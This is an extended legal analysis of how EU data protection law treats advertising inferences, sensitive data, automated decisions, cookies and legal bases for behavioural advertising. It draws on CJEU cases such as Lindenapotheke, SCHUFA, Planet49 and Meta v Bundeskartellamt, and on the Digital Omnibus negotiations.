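In Example 14 of the EDPB's draft, a bank has an anonymised file of past loans in which people with a certain combination of attributes often fail to repay. The bank applies this finding to a new applicant who was never in the file and infers that the loan would be risky. The inference is personal data about the applicant, but it does not turn the loan file into personal data. Because the inference comes from a generalisation about borrowers, it does not violate the board's No Inference criterion.

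The better view is that a finding about past borrowers is not a later applicant's personal data, even though a rule based on it may lead a lender to refuse them a loan. Under *Nowak*, an effect on someone's interests can be enough for information to relate to them, and on that argument the finding would relate to every later applicant with the same attributes. But exam questions also affect a candidate's result, and the Court in *Nowak* did not regard them as the candidate's data.

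The applicant can therefore ask the bank for their own details and for the inference, but has no right under the GDPR to inspect or correct the earlier borrowers' anonymised loan records used to produce it. The bank needed a legal basis to anonymise those records, because the EDPB treats anonymisation as processing. This requirement protects the earlier borrowers but does little for the applicant.

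### Guesses about health, politics and sexuality

Article 9(1) of the GDPR prohibits processing personal data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also prohibits processing genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about a person's health, sex life or sexual orientation. Article 9(2) lists exceptions, mostly for settings such as healthcare, employment and research. A company that wants to use such data for advertising will usually need the person's explicit consent.

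The CJEU has held that the GDPR's prohibition on processing sensitive data applies even when the sensitive information can only be deduced. The case, *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), usually called *OT*, concerned a Lithuanian law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. A name is not sensitive in itself, but the couple's names together can reveal the person's sexual orientation.

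The Court held that publishing data that could indirectly disclose someone's sexual orientation counts as processing sensitive data. Article 9 uses "revealing" for political opinions and beliefs but "concerning" for health and sexual orientation, which seems to require a more direct link. The Court rejected this distinction because the GDPR defines data "concerning health" as data that reveal someone's health status, and because a narrower reading would have weakened the extra protection that Article 9 is meant to provide.

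The deduction does not have to be certain. In the CJEU case *Lindenapotheke* (2024), a German pharmacy had sold non-prescription medicines on Amazon, and a competitor sued because the pharmacy had not obtained customers' explicit consent to process their orders. The German court was unsure whether an order was health data, since the customer might be buying for somebody else. The CJEU held that it was, even if the medicine was for the customer only "with a certain degree of probability". Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Using data protection law to fight data-related anticompetitive conduct* (2024) calls this a "probabilities test" and expects it to matter for other businesses with broadly health-related data. The Court added that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it.

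After the ruling, it is hard to argue that a label such as "likely pregnant" is not health data because it is only a guess. Suppose 2% of women of Marta's age are pregnant, and pregnant women are 20 times as likely as others to open an article about folic acid. When Marta opens the article, the odds that she is pregnant rise from 2:98 to 40:98, a probability of about 29%. The label is then wrong for most of the women who receive it. It is still health data about Marta because the bidder has recorded a conclusion about her health, whether or not that conclusion is true.

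#### Interest categories

Advertising companies often describe such segments as interests. Someone in the category "diabetes awareness" might have diabetes, look after a parent who does, or be a nurse. In an opinion written before the CJEU ruled on a case about Meta, Advocate General Athanasios Rantos, an independent adviser to the Court, doubted whether it was relevant or always possible to separate people "merely being interested in certain information" from people who belong to the category (quoted in JD Supra's *CJEU Advocate General Issues Opinion*). The Court accepted in its 2023 judgment, *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, that visits to certain websites can themselves reveal sensitive information.

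The company's position isn't much better if the data is about a relative. In *Lindenapotheke*, the Court looked at whether the data could reveal something about the customer "or any other person", provided that person was identifiable. An interest in diabetes may therefore be sensitive data about Marta's father if the company can tell who he is.

In 2021, the Norwegian data protection authority fined the dating app Grindr 65 million kroner for sharing users' data with advertisers. Norway is not in the EU but applies the GDPR. Grindr argued that being one of its users did not reveal a particular sexual orientation, but the authority thought that using an app for gay, bisexual, transgender and queer people strongly suggested that a person belonged to a sexual minority. The Oslo District Court upheld the fine in 2024. Meta announced in 2021 that it would remove advertising categories such as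 "World Diabetes Day" and "LGBT culture".

A lookalike audience can raise the same problem even if its label reveals nothing. If a fertility clinic uploads its patient list, the network may call the result "audience 7", but it knows that the clinic supplied the list and that the people in the audience resemble the patients. How much this reveals about each person in the audience depends on how well the model works. If it selects people because they have been reading about fertility treatment, the audience is probably health data. If it has mostly found women in their thirties who live near the clinic, the case for calling the audience health data is weaker.

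Explicit consent requires more than a general "accept". In *Lindenapotheke*, the Court described it as consent to particular operations, whose features and purposes the company has explained accurately, fully and clearly. Article 26(3) of the EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing adverts based on profiling with sensitive data, even with explicit consent.

### Whether every browsing history becomes sensitive

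If Article 9 applies whenever something sensitive could be deduced from the data, it might cover almost any browsing history. Suppose one page in a hundred reveals something about its reader's health, politics, religion or sexuality. If page views were independent, a history of 300 pages would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of containing at least one such page. Sensitive pages actually come in clusters, so the share of histories affected would be lower, but long histories would rarely be free of them. The EDPB also notes that if a company cannot process the sensitive and other data in a dataset separately, the whole dataset counts as sensitive, so one article about chemotherapy could bring a year of unrelated reading under Article 9.

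Lawyers who advise companies find this hard to accept. HÄRTING's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops* calls the Court's interpretation of Article 9 extremely broad. The Advocate General in *Lindenapotheke* had proposed a narrower test, under which an order is not health data if it supports only hypothetical or imprecise conclusions. The Court reached the opposite result, as Bird & Bird's *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision* notes.

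One way to limit the ruling is to count only the inferences that a company draws or intends to draw. The bidder's "likely pregnant" label would then be sensitive, but the log containing the article about folic acid would not. The UK regulator's guidance has taken roughly this approach to weak inferences, treating an educated guess as sensitive only if the organisation intends to act on it. The approach is practical, but EU companies can hardly rely on it after *Lindenapotheke*, because the Court considered it irrelevant that the pharmacy wasn't trying to find out who was ill.

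A more promising limit, based on the facts of the case, is the strength of the connection between the data and a sensitive trait. The Court reasoned that an order connects an identifiable person with a medicine and with the conditions that the medicine treats. On this reading, a record of someone visiting a page about chemotherapy would be sensitive data. An article about cycling has no such connection with an illness, even if cyclists are slightly less likely to have heart disease. If every small change in probability counted, nearly all data about people would be sensitive and the separate list in Article 9 would have no purpose. The Court has not said how strong the connection must be, so there will be disputes about pages in between, such as a diet plan or an interview with a party leader.

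Privacy advocates can also accept much of the objection but deny that it is a problem. A year of someone's reading across hundreds of sites often does reveal an illness or a political opinion, and Article 9 exists because such knowledge can do harm. Companies can avoid logging certain pages or choose adverts by the content of the page. This reply is persuasive for the exchange, which follows people from site to site. It is less persuasive for a newspaper that stores what its subscribers read to recommend articles, because the newspaper cannot leave out its political coverage.

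The EU legislature could narrow Article 9. A draft of the Digital Omnibus that leaked in November 2025 would have limited Article 9's stricter protection to data that directly reveal a sensitive characteristic, which would have undone much of *OT* and *Lindenapotheke*. The Commission left that change out of the proposal it published.

### When a prediction becomes a decision

Article 22 adds protection when a company acts on a prediction without human involvement. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Privacy Laws & Business's *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) gives credit checks and automated aptitude tests for job applicants as examples of automated decision-making. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision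 making, including profiling* lists the exceptions as express consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by EU or national law. In each case the person must have safeguards, which may include a right to human intervention.

In many industries one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, rates how likely people are to pay their debts and sells the ratings to lenders. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and argued that the lender made the decisions. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), the CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

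The Court wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so companies must comply with it even if nobody objects.

#### Adverts and prices

Choosing an advert is usually fully automated, so whether Article 22 applies depends on how serious the effect is. Under the Working Party's 2018 guidelines, which the EDPB later endorsed, targeted advertising typically doesn't have a significant effect, as when an online fashion shop advertises to women aged 25 to 35 in the Brussels region. The effect may be significant if the tracking is very intrusive or the advertiser exploits a known weakness. For example, someone in financial difficulty who keeps seeing adverts for high-interest loans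 may take one out and sink further into debt.

The bicycle advert therefore falls outside Article 22. The "will pay more" score could fall within it if a shop used the score to set Marta's price automatically. Under the guidelines, personalised prices can have a significant effect if they are high enough to stop someone from buying. Paying €5 more for a bicycle lamp would not qualify, but a much higher price for insurance might. Under *SCHUFA*, the bidder that supplied the score could itself be making the decision if the shop drew strongly on it.

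Job adverts are harder to classify. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) bought Facebook adverts in the United States and gave them identical target audiences. Facebook's system showed adverts for lumber jobs to an audience that was about 90% male, and adverts for supermarket cashiers to one that was about 85% female. Women as a group lose opportunities when they are not shown the lumber adverts. But Article 22 applies to decisions about individuals, and a woman who misses one advert may find the job elsewhere. She is also unlikely to know there was anything to challenge. Discrimination law may suit such cases better.

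### How well the law protects an inference

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that inferences are "economy class" personal data, because even when an inference counts as personal data, people have weaker rights over it than over the data they supplied. For example, the right to take one's data to another company covers only data the person "provided", which regulators take to include observed behaviour but not conclusions drawn from it.

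*Nowak* supports both their argument and the broad definition. The Court held that Nowak could not use the right to rectification to correct his wrong answers, because accuracy depends on the purpose of the data and the exam was meant to record what he knew that day. He could complain if the institute had mixed up his script with another candidate's, or if the comments did not correctly record what the examiner thought. By the same logic, "29% likely to be pregnant" may be accurate as a record of what the model calculated, even though Marta is not pregnant. In an example from the Working Party's guidelines, a computer places a patient in the group most likely to develop heart disease. The profile isn't necessarily inaccurate if the patient never becomes ill, although the patient may be able to add a statement to it.

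Wachter and Mittelstadt propose requiring companies to justify high-risk inferences before using them. A company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the method is statistically reliable. The person could then challenge an unreasonable inference. This would help the loan applicant in the EDPB's example more than any right to see the data, because the rule may be poor even if all the applicant's details are correct.

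The law has since moved somewhat in their direction. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that trade secrets do not justify automatically refusing to give one. But this right depends on Article 22, so it doesn't cover most of the predictions used for ordinary adverts. Marta's main protection there is Article 21, which lets her object to profiling for direct marketing without giving a reason, though she first has to know who is profiling her.

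The Digital Omnibus would have loosened Article 22. The Commission proposed to rewrite it as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed, and to let companies rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. Companies would no longer have had to show that they needed to automate the decision, which would have ended doubts about whether a lender must keep employees for decisions that software can make. According to EDRi, which welcomed the change, the Council's first compromise text, from early 2026, deleted the amendment and its recital. That text was only a draft, and member states kept negotiating until October.

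## The separate consent rule for reading a user's device

The ad exchange needs Marta's consent to put the cookie u-48213 on her laptop, even if a court decides that the number is not personal data. This duty comes from the ePrivacy rule, Article 5(3) of a 2002 directive that each member state has written into its own law. Users must receive clear and comprehensive information before they consent. Consent is not required for transmitting a communication or for providing a service that the user has explicitly requested.

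### The Planet49 judgment

The leading case arose from an online prize draw that the German company Planet49 ran in September 2013. Entrants typed their name and address above two checkboxes. To take part, they had to tick the first, agreeing to marketing from sponsors. The second was already ticked and allowed Planet49 to set cookies that recorded which products the entrant looked at on advertisers' websites. Each cookie held a random number, which the company linked to the entrant's registration details. A consumer federation sued, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the CJEU whether a pre-ticked box was valid consent and whether it mattered that the cookies involved personal data.

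In *Planet49* (2019), the CJEU held that a pre-ticked box is not consent, because a company cannot tell whether someone who left the tick in place agreed to the cookies or never noticed the box. The Court also relied on a 2009 amendment to the rule that replaced users' right to refuse with a requirement that the user has "given his or her consent". Pressing the button to enter Planet49's lottery wasn't consent to the cookies, because consent has to relate specifically to the processing in question. Planet49 also had to tell entrants how long the cookies would last and whether third parties could access them.

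The Court then held that the rule covers any information on the device, personal or not. Article 5(3) refers to "information" without limiting it to personal data, and its purpose is to protect the user's private sphere, including from hidden identifiers that enter a device without the user's knowledge. The Court included this holding in the operative part of the judgment, although it could have left the question open because Planet49 had accepted that its cookies involved personal data. An advertising company therefore cannot avoid this rule by proving that a cookie ID identifies nobody.

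### What counts as storage and access

The EDPB's *Guidelines 2/2023 on Technical Scope of Art. 5(3) of ePrivacy Directive* (2023) give the most detailed account of the rule's scope. The board adopted the final version in October 2024, with only limited differences from the 2023 draft, according to LexisNexis' *EDPB's final EU ePrivacy Article 5(3) 'cookie rule' Guidelines* (2024).

"Information" includes data that the user, the manufacturer or anyone else put on the device. The rule therefore covers an app that reads a phone's hardware address, even though the manufacturer set that address. It also covers a company that plants a virus on the device, even though doing so may involve no personal data.

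"Terminal equipment" means a device at the end of a connection, such as a laptop, a phone, a connected television or a car. A device that only relays messages without changing them does not count. The rule applies only if the communications service is publicly available, but a service open only to paying subscribers can still qualify.

Storing information on a device and gaining access to information on it each trigger the rule separately, and different companies can carry them out. Storage counts however brief or small it is, and the EDPB includes storage in a device's working memory, which is usually wiped when the power goes off. Gaining access means taking active steps to obtain information from the device, usually by instructing it to send something. With a cookie, for example, the server instructs the browser to return the cookie's value with each later request.

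### The two exceptions

The transmission exception covers, for example, a cookie that keeps a visitor connected to the same server when a site uses several. The service exception covers cookies that remember a shopping basket, a login or a language choice. For this exception, access must be "strictly necessary" for the service the user requested. Tracking Marta does not meet that test, because she asked for the cycling article and the site can deliver it without tracking her, even if advertising pays for it.

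In a 2012 opinion, the Article 29 Working Party said that a cookie with several purposes is exempt from consent only if every purpose is exempt. A social network can use a login cookie to keep Marta signed in without asking her. If it also reads that cookie on other websites to choose adverts, it needs her consent for that use. The Working Party did not think the exceptions covered a site's own visitor statistics, but it saw little risk in them and suggested that legislators add an exemption. France already allows some audience measurement without consent.

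### From cookies to chatbots

Third-party advertising cookies clearly fall under the rule. So do advertising IDs, because an app that reads an ID gains access to it, even though the operating system created the ID.

The rule covers fingerprinting when a site's code asks the browser for its fonts or screen size. It is less clear whether the rule covers a site that uses only what every browser sends anyway, such as its version and preferred language. The EDPB says the rule "may still apply" where one party sets up the mechanism that makes a device send information and another receives it. But a company that merely reads incoming requests can reasonably argue that it took no active step to access the device.

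Tracking pixels, which are tiny, usually invisible images, are more disputed. When Marta opens a newsletter, her mail program requests the image from an address containing a code that the sender gave only to her, and the sender learns that she opened the message. A tracking link works similarly when she clicks it. The EDPB considers that both involve storage, because the browser or mail program temporarily keeps the address or image in its cache, and access, because the device sends the code back. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, authorities had not previously asserted in a prominent way that tracking links fall under Article 5(3).

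Critics answer that a browser that follows a link only requests the address it was given, and nobody has looked inside the device. Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023) warns that this reading may have unintended consequences. But academics in computer science and law welcomed the guidelines in their consultation response (Santos, Bielova and colleagues, *Comments to the Guidelines 2/2023 on Technical Scope of Art. 5(3)*).

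The caching argument is too broad, because it would extend the rule to ordinary pictures and text, which browsers also cache. The access argument is stronger for a code unique to Marta, because the sender places it on her device in order to get it back, much as with a cookie. It is weaker for a link that ends in "newsletter" for every recipient, since the site can use it to learn where its readers come from but not to distinguish between them. Even so, under *Planet49* the rule applies whether or not the information is personal data. The CJEU does not appear to have ruled on pixels or links.

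The EDPB's position on IP addresses is difficult to apply. A server needs an IP address to send Marta the page, and nobody suggests that she must consent to that. But a company might also use the address to recognise her household. The EDPB considers that this use falls under the rule if the address originates from the user's equipment. A fixed address on a home router can qualify, and so can an address under the newer IPv6 system, because the device partly determines it. An address that a mobile operator shares among many customers may not. A website often cannot tell which kind it has received, so the EDPB expects it to follow the rule unless it can establish that the address does not come from the user's equipment. Opponents can point out that internet providers assign most addresses, so a server that records one has hardly accessed anything stored on Marta's laptop.

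#### Where the rule stops

Article 5(3) does not apply when the news site lists the articles that its own server delivered to Marta while she was logged in, or when it trains its "read next" model on that list. The GDPR applies to both. However, if the site reads her login cookie partly to attach page views to an advertising profile, the Working Party's approach to multi-purpose cookies suggests that it needs consent for that purpose.

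The boundary favours companies whose users log in. A video platform can learn what millions of people watch from its own records, while an ad exchange has to access the browsers of people visiting other companies' websites to get comparable data. The boundary also affects transfers between servers. If the bicycle shop sends a social network a list of purchases from its customer database, nobody accesses a device at that moment, but the shop may have needed consent earlier if it collected some of the data with a cookie.

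Text typed into a chatbot is a borderline case for this rule. On an ordinary reading, Marta is sending a message, and the company isn't taking anything from her device. On the EDPB's reading, the rule could apply because her words are briefly in the laptop's memory and the chatbot's code instructs the browser to send them. The guidelines similarly treat an email address typed into a web form when a company collects it as a tracking identifier. Even if the rule applies, the service exception would cover sending the question, because the chatbot needs it to answer.

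The wider reading would matter if the company also collected the text for training. Training a future model is not strictly necessary to answer Marta today, so this purpose arguably falls outside the exception. But the company normally makes a single transfer, which it needs to answer her anyway, and decides later what to do with its copy. The better view is that the GDPR governs that later use. It would be different if the chatbot's app also read her files, contacts or advertising ID for training, because none of that is part of the message she chose to send.

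### Fines for cookies

Most of the large fines have been for ordinary cookies, which are not part of these disputes. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has imposed many of them. Under the GDPR, the Irish authority usually leads cases against companies whose main EU establishment is in Ireland. This does not apply to the ePrivacy rule, so the CNIL can act directly when a company reads devices in France. France's highest administrative court confirmed this in a case about Google in January 2022.

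In September 2025 the CNIL fined Google €325 million. Part of the fine was for showing adverts among the emails in Gmail inboxes, which breached a separate rule on marketing messages. The rest concerned cookies. People creating a Google account could choose between personalised and generic adverts, but Google steered them towards the personalised kind and did not make clear that they could not use its services without accepting advertising cookies. The CNIL gave Google six months to comply, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay after that.

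On the same day, the CNIL fined the fashion retailer Shein €150 million. Shein's French site placed advertising cookies before visitors had made any choice, and its banners did not explain the cookies properly. When visitors clicked "refuse all", the site still placed new cookies and kept reading old ones. In November 2025, the CNIL fined the publisher of the French *Vanity Fair* site €750,000 and American Express's French card business €1.5 million for similar faults.

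The CNIL has applied the rule to phone identifiers too. In December 2022 it fined Apple €8 million for reading identifiers on iPhones to target adverts in its App Store without first getting consent. That month it also fined the games company Voodoo €3 million because, when users refused tracking in the iPhone's own prompt, Voodoo read another identifier and used it for advertising.

### The Commission's proposal

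In the Digital Omnibus of November 2025, the Commission proposed moving much of the cookie rule into the GDPR. A new Article 88a would apply whenever the information on a person's device is personal data or leads to the processing of personal data. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive would still cover everything else. Consent would still be required by default, but Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, notes that companies could measure their own audience and protect security without it.

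The move has some appeal, because one law and one authority would govern both the cookie and what a company does with the data. But a company would again have to decide whether a cookie ID was personal data before it knew which law applied to reading it, a question *Planet49* had made unnecessary. Under the Commission's proposed definition of personal data, the same cookie could then fall under the GDPR for one company and the ePrivacy Directive for another. The GDPR's system of lead authorities would probably also have applied, so a case like the CNIL's against Google's cookies could have gone to the Irish authority.

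Article 88b would have required websites to follow an automatic signal. Marta would set her preference once, her browser would send it with every page request, and sites would have to accept it as her answer. Large browser makers would have had four years to offer the function (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). The Commission's draft exempted news media from this requirement.

Browsers can already send users' privacy choices to websites. With Global Privacy Control, the browser includes a single value in its request to signal that the site should not sell or share the user's data. This signal is legally binding in several American jurisdictions. *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix Google lobbied out* (Rijo, 2026) cites a May 2026 study which found that Global Privacy Control could reduce the number of consent banners in Europe but not eliminate them without a change in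 the law. An objection to selling data does not settle whether a company may read the user's device, which is the question in Article 5(3). Another standard, Advanced Data Protection Control, lets users agree to particular purposes and companies.

### The Council's version

Member states were divided about the move from the start. A note by the Council presidency in early 2026 recorded "serious concerns" among some of them, but broader support for new exemptions (Council of the EU). In June the presidency dropped the browser signal from its draft while keeping Article 88a, as PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying* reported. Governments still could not agree, and in July the presidency asked them about expanding the list of exempt cookies (Tar (2026), *EU member states asked about cookie exemptions ahead of digital rules talks*). The position of 21 October strikes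 out both articles and leaves the rule in the ePrivacy Directive, with six exemptions that Cornelißen sets out:

| Purpose | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Transmitting a communication | Technically necessary for the communication |
| Providing a service the user has explicitly requested | Includes the functions of that service |
| Measuring the provider's own audience | Anonymous totals, compiled by the provider or its contractor; no sharing, combining with outside data or other use |
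| Measuring the audience of a media service | Follows the European Media Freedom Act; pseudonymised data; no tracking beyond the service |
| Technical security | Security of the service or the user's device |
| Measuring contextual adverts | Adverts matched to the content on screen; no profiling and no data from other sites |

Rijo reports that cookies limiting how often someone sees a contextual advert would also be exempt.

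Under this text, Marta's news site could count its readers without asking her. It could also count clicks on the bicycle advert that it shows to everyone beside the cycling article. It could not feed the reader statistics into a recommendation model, because the exemption for measuring its own audience allows no other use. The exchange would still need consent to set u-48213, to sync it with k-907 or to read it on another site. None of the six exemptions covers tracking across websites, and the records that the bidder uses to learn to predict clicks depend on that tracking.

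The Council would also require sites to let people refuse with one click. After a refusal, a site could not ask again about the same purpose for at least four months, compared with six in the Commission's proposal. Someone who always refuses could therefore face the same question three times a year on each site instead of twice. A site also has to store the refusal, usually in a cookie. If Marta clears her cookies or opens a private window, the site may be unable to detect her earlier refusal and can show the banner again. A browser signal would avoid this problem because her preference would stay in her browser's settings.

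### What publishers, advertisers and privacy groups want

Publishers and broadcasters objected mainly to the limits on measuring audiences. Agence Europe's *European media associations call for changes to consent model in Digital Omnibus* reports that media associations told legislators that "third parties authorised by advertisers and publishers" should also be able to measure without consent. Advertisers often want someone other than the seller to count the audience. An article summarised by PYMNTS adds that an exemption for in-house measurement favours large platforms, which have huge audiences, over small publishers that rely on shared systems. This argument is strong because those platforms already learn a great deal from their own servers without the exemption. The Council's separate exemption for media services appears to address part of it.

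Industry groups wanted to go further. In a joint statement from May 2026, published by the software association BSA, they asked that companies be allowed to use cookies under any of the GDPR's six legal bases. An advertising company could then claim a legitimate interest in reading Marta's browser and leave it to her to object. For much of the industry, this would come close to restoring the right to refuse that the EU replaced in 2009. The Council did not adopt the proposal.

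The browser signal produced the sharpest conflict. egta (2026), an association of television and radio advertising sellers, argued that centralised consent in the browser would undermine the sustainability of European media. Dachwitz (2026) reports in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* that Google and the German government also opposed the signal.

On the other side, 19 organisations, businesses and academics, including the privacy group noyb and the European Consumer Organisation, asked the EU institutions on 10 September 2026 to restore Article 88b. They oppose most of the Omnibus but called the signal its only simplification that would benefit people (Rijo). The technologist Robin Berjon expects it to help advertising-funded media too (Berjon, *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*).

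The media companies' fear is plausible, because people who could refuse everywhere at once would probably refuse more often. But if tracking earns money only because refusing is tiresome, there is reason to doubt the consent that banners now collect. A better objection is that Marta may dislike tracking in general but be willing to accept it from a newspaper she wants to support, and a single yes or no for the whole web wouldn't let her make that exception. The coalition's answer is a signal that can differ by company and purpose, which is harder to design but would let her do so.

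Parliament could still bring the signal back. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Parliament's political groups were far apart on the Omnibus in early October, and the coalition wants its negotiators to build a compromise from amendments that members have already proposed. If the Council's approach prevails, each country will have 24 months after the law enters into force to change its cookie rules, so Marta may not see any difference until 2029 or later.

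## When behavioural advertising needs consent

If Marta accepts the exchange's cookie, the exchange may read u-48213 on her laptop, but both it and the bidder still need a legal basis under the GDPR for using the records. Consent is only one of the six legal bases in Article 6.

Three of the six grounds are of little use for advertising. No law requires the bidder to profile Marta, the profiling isn't needed to protect anyone's life, and the bidder has no public task. That leaves contract, legitimate interest and consent. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has relied on each of these since 2018, and much of the law comes from disputes about its choices.

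### How Facebook combined its data

The main judgment, the CJEU's *Meta Platforms Inc. v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), began as a competition case. Facebook was free to use and earned its money from adverts matched to users' shopping habits, interests, purchasing power and personal situation. To match them, Meta collected data on Facebook itself and what the Court called "off-Facebook data", which came from Meta's other services, such as Instagram and WhatsApp, and from other companies' websites and apps that used its "Facebook Business Tools". If the bicycle shop's website used these tools, Meta could link a record of the bicycle lamps Marta looked at to her Facebook account, even if she bought none. Users accepted all of this by clicking "Sign up" and could not join otherwise.

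In February 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited Meta from linking off-Facebook data to German users' accounts without their consent, and from making that consent a condition of using Facebook. The authority considered that Meta was abusing its dominant position by imposing terms that breached the GDPR. Meta challenged the decision before a court in Düsseldorf, which asked the CJEU whether a competition authority may assess compliance with the GDPR and whether any legal basis could cover what Meta was doing.

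On 4 July 2023 the CJEU held that a competition authority may make such an assessment if it needs one to establish an abuse. The competition authority must consult the data protection authorities when in doubt, and it cannot depart from their decisions on the same or similar terms. The CJEU left the Düsseldorf court to apply the ruling to the case, but Meta withdrew its challenge in 2024, so that court never ruled. By then Meta had introduced an accounts centre for managing its different services, which the Bundeskartellamt's *CJEU decision in Facebook proceeding* called an important step.

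### Contract

When the GDPR began to apply in May 2018, Meta required users to accept new terms of use, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. From then on it treated personalised advertising as part of its contract with users, arguing that Facebook promised them a personalised service and could not deliver it without profiling them. In July 2019 it added a term stating that users agree to see adverts instead of paying.

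Under the CJEU's strict test, processing is necessary for a contract only if it is "objectively indispensable" to something the company owes the user, so that the company could not provide the main service without it. Useful processing fails the test if there is a workable, less intrusive alternative, and usefulness alone is not enough. Nor is it enough that the terms mention the processing, because a company could then give itself a legal basis by adding a clause. If a contract covers several services that can work separately, the company has to pass the test for each one.

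The Court thought a personalised feed was useful to Facebook's users but did not appear necessary, because Meta could offer an equivalent network without it. Data from Instagram and WhatsApp did not appear necessary for Facebook either, since people can use each service without the others. Under this ground the Court examined only personalised content and the combined use of Meta's services. The argument that personalised adverts are necessary is weaker still, because hardly anyone joins a social network for the adverts, whereas some people join partly for a personalised feed. Facebook can show Marta her friends' photos just as well if the advert beside them is the same for everyone in Portugal.

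Meta's best reply is that adverts pay for the network, so it could not provide the service without them. The legal scholar Barczentewicz, in *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case*, thinks Meta's criticism of the regulators' view of contract has merit. However, the test concerns what Meta owes its users, which does not include keeping its business profitable. Meta could also sell adverts that do not require profiling users, although it might earn less.

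In a pending case, Advocate General Laila Medina proposed in November 2026 that the CJEU forbid companies to call a service "free" if users must provide data for commercial use (the CJEU's *A social network is not free when you pay with your data* (2026)). Her opinion interprets consumer protection law and does not create a new legal ground for processing data under the GDPR. Meta could argue that if data are the price of Facebook, collecting them is as necessary as collecting a subscription fee, but the payment she describes includes the user's consent to commercial use.

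Regulators had rejected the contract ground before the Court did. Max Schrems's privacy group, noyb, complained about Facebook and Instagram on the day the GDPR began to apply. The Irish authority, which leads supervision of Meta, was inclined to accept contract as a basis, but other national authorities objected and the EDPB overruled it. In January 2023 the Irish authority fined Meta €390 million over the two services. Meta disagreed with the decisions but switched to legitimate interest in April.

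### Legitimate interest

A company can rely on Article 6(1)(f) only if it is pursuing a legitimate interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the person's interests and rights don't outweigh it. If the company uses this ground for direct marketing, it doesn't need the person's consent first, but it has to stop if they object.

The bidder can probably meet the legitimate interest condition. Recital 47 of the GDPR accepts that direct marketing may be a legitimate interest. In a 2024 case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors, the CJEU confirmed that a purely commercial interest can qualify as long as it is lawful. The bidder must also tell people which interest it is pursuing. This is harder for the bidder than for Facebook, because Marta never visits the bidder's website and may learn of the bidder only from a long list in a cookie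 banner.

Whether tracking is necessary depends on how the bidder describes its interest. The bicycle advert was worth about 1.3 cents when shown to an unknown browser and 9.5 cents when shown to Marta. If 2% of people reading a cycling article click on the advert, whoever they are, it is worth 4 cents beside that article, and the bidder needs no browsing history to show it there. Such placement may be enough if the bidder's interest is to sell bicycle adverts, but earning as much as possible from each page view requires tracking.

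The Court asks whether the company could reasonably achieve its aim "just as effectively" by less intrusive means, which helps the bidder if it can define its aim narrowly. But the Court also reads this condition together with data minimisation, the principle that a company may use only the data it needs for its purpose. In the tennis case, it pointed out that the association could have asked its members before passing on their details. Requiring this in every case would go too far, because a company can nearly always ask, so legitimate interest would hardly ever apply. The suggestion is more reasonable when a company is selling data to strangers.

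The bidder's case is weakest when its interests are weighed against Marta's. This weighing considers factors such as what people can reasonably expect, the scale of the processing and its effect on them, with particular attention to children. In the 2023 judgment, the Court held that users of a free social network cannot reasonably expect it to use their data for personalised adverts without their consent. Their interests therefore outweighed Meta's, even though the adverts financed the network. The Court added that Meta monitored a large part, if not almost all, of its users' online activities, which could make them feel that it was continuously watching their private lives.

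Marta knows she has a Facebook account, but she has no account with the bidder and has probably never heard of it. She cannot expect an article she reads on Monday to affect what the bidder offers for her page view on another site on Friday. If Meta's interest did not outweigh its users' rights, the bidder's interest seems very unlikely to outweigh hers.

#### How far the ruling reaches

Lawyers disagree about whether the ruling excludes legitimate interest for all personalised advertising. McDermott's *EU Top Court* advises companies that still use this ground to balance the interests carefully, add safeguards and document their assessment, which assumes the ground remains available. The questions before the Court concerned data from outside Facebook, and the Court emphasised the amount of that data. A company that uses a few facts from its own service could argue its case is different.

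The judgment gives more support to a broad reading, at least for social networks, because the Court reached its conclusion about users' expectations first and mentioned the scale of the monitoring as an additional point. In October 2024 the Irish authority fined LinkedIn €310 million for having no appropriate lawful basis, as the law firm DAC Beachcroft summarises it. LinkedIn had relied on all three grounds for different parts of its advertising and analysis, and the authority rejected each of them. It rejected legitimate interest even for targeting adverts with data from LinkedIn's own service.

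Meta's use of legitimate interest lasted only a few months. Ten days after the judgment, the Norwegian authority temporarily banned behavioural advertising on Facebook and Instagram that relied on contract or legitimate interest, and in August it began fining Meta one million kroner a day. The authority then asked the EDPB for a permanent ban across Europe. The board agreed on 27 October in its *Urgent Binding Decision 01/2023* (2023). According to an EDPB (2023) statement, the Irish authority imposed the ban on 10 November. By then, Meta had announced that it would ask for consent and offer a paid version to people who refused.

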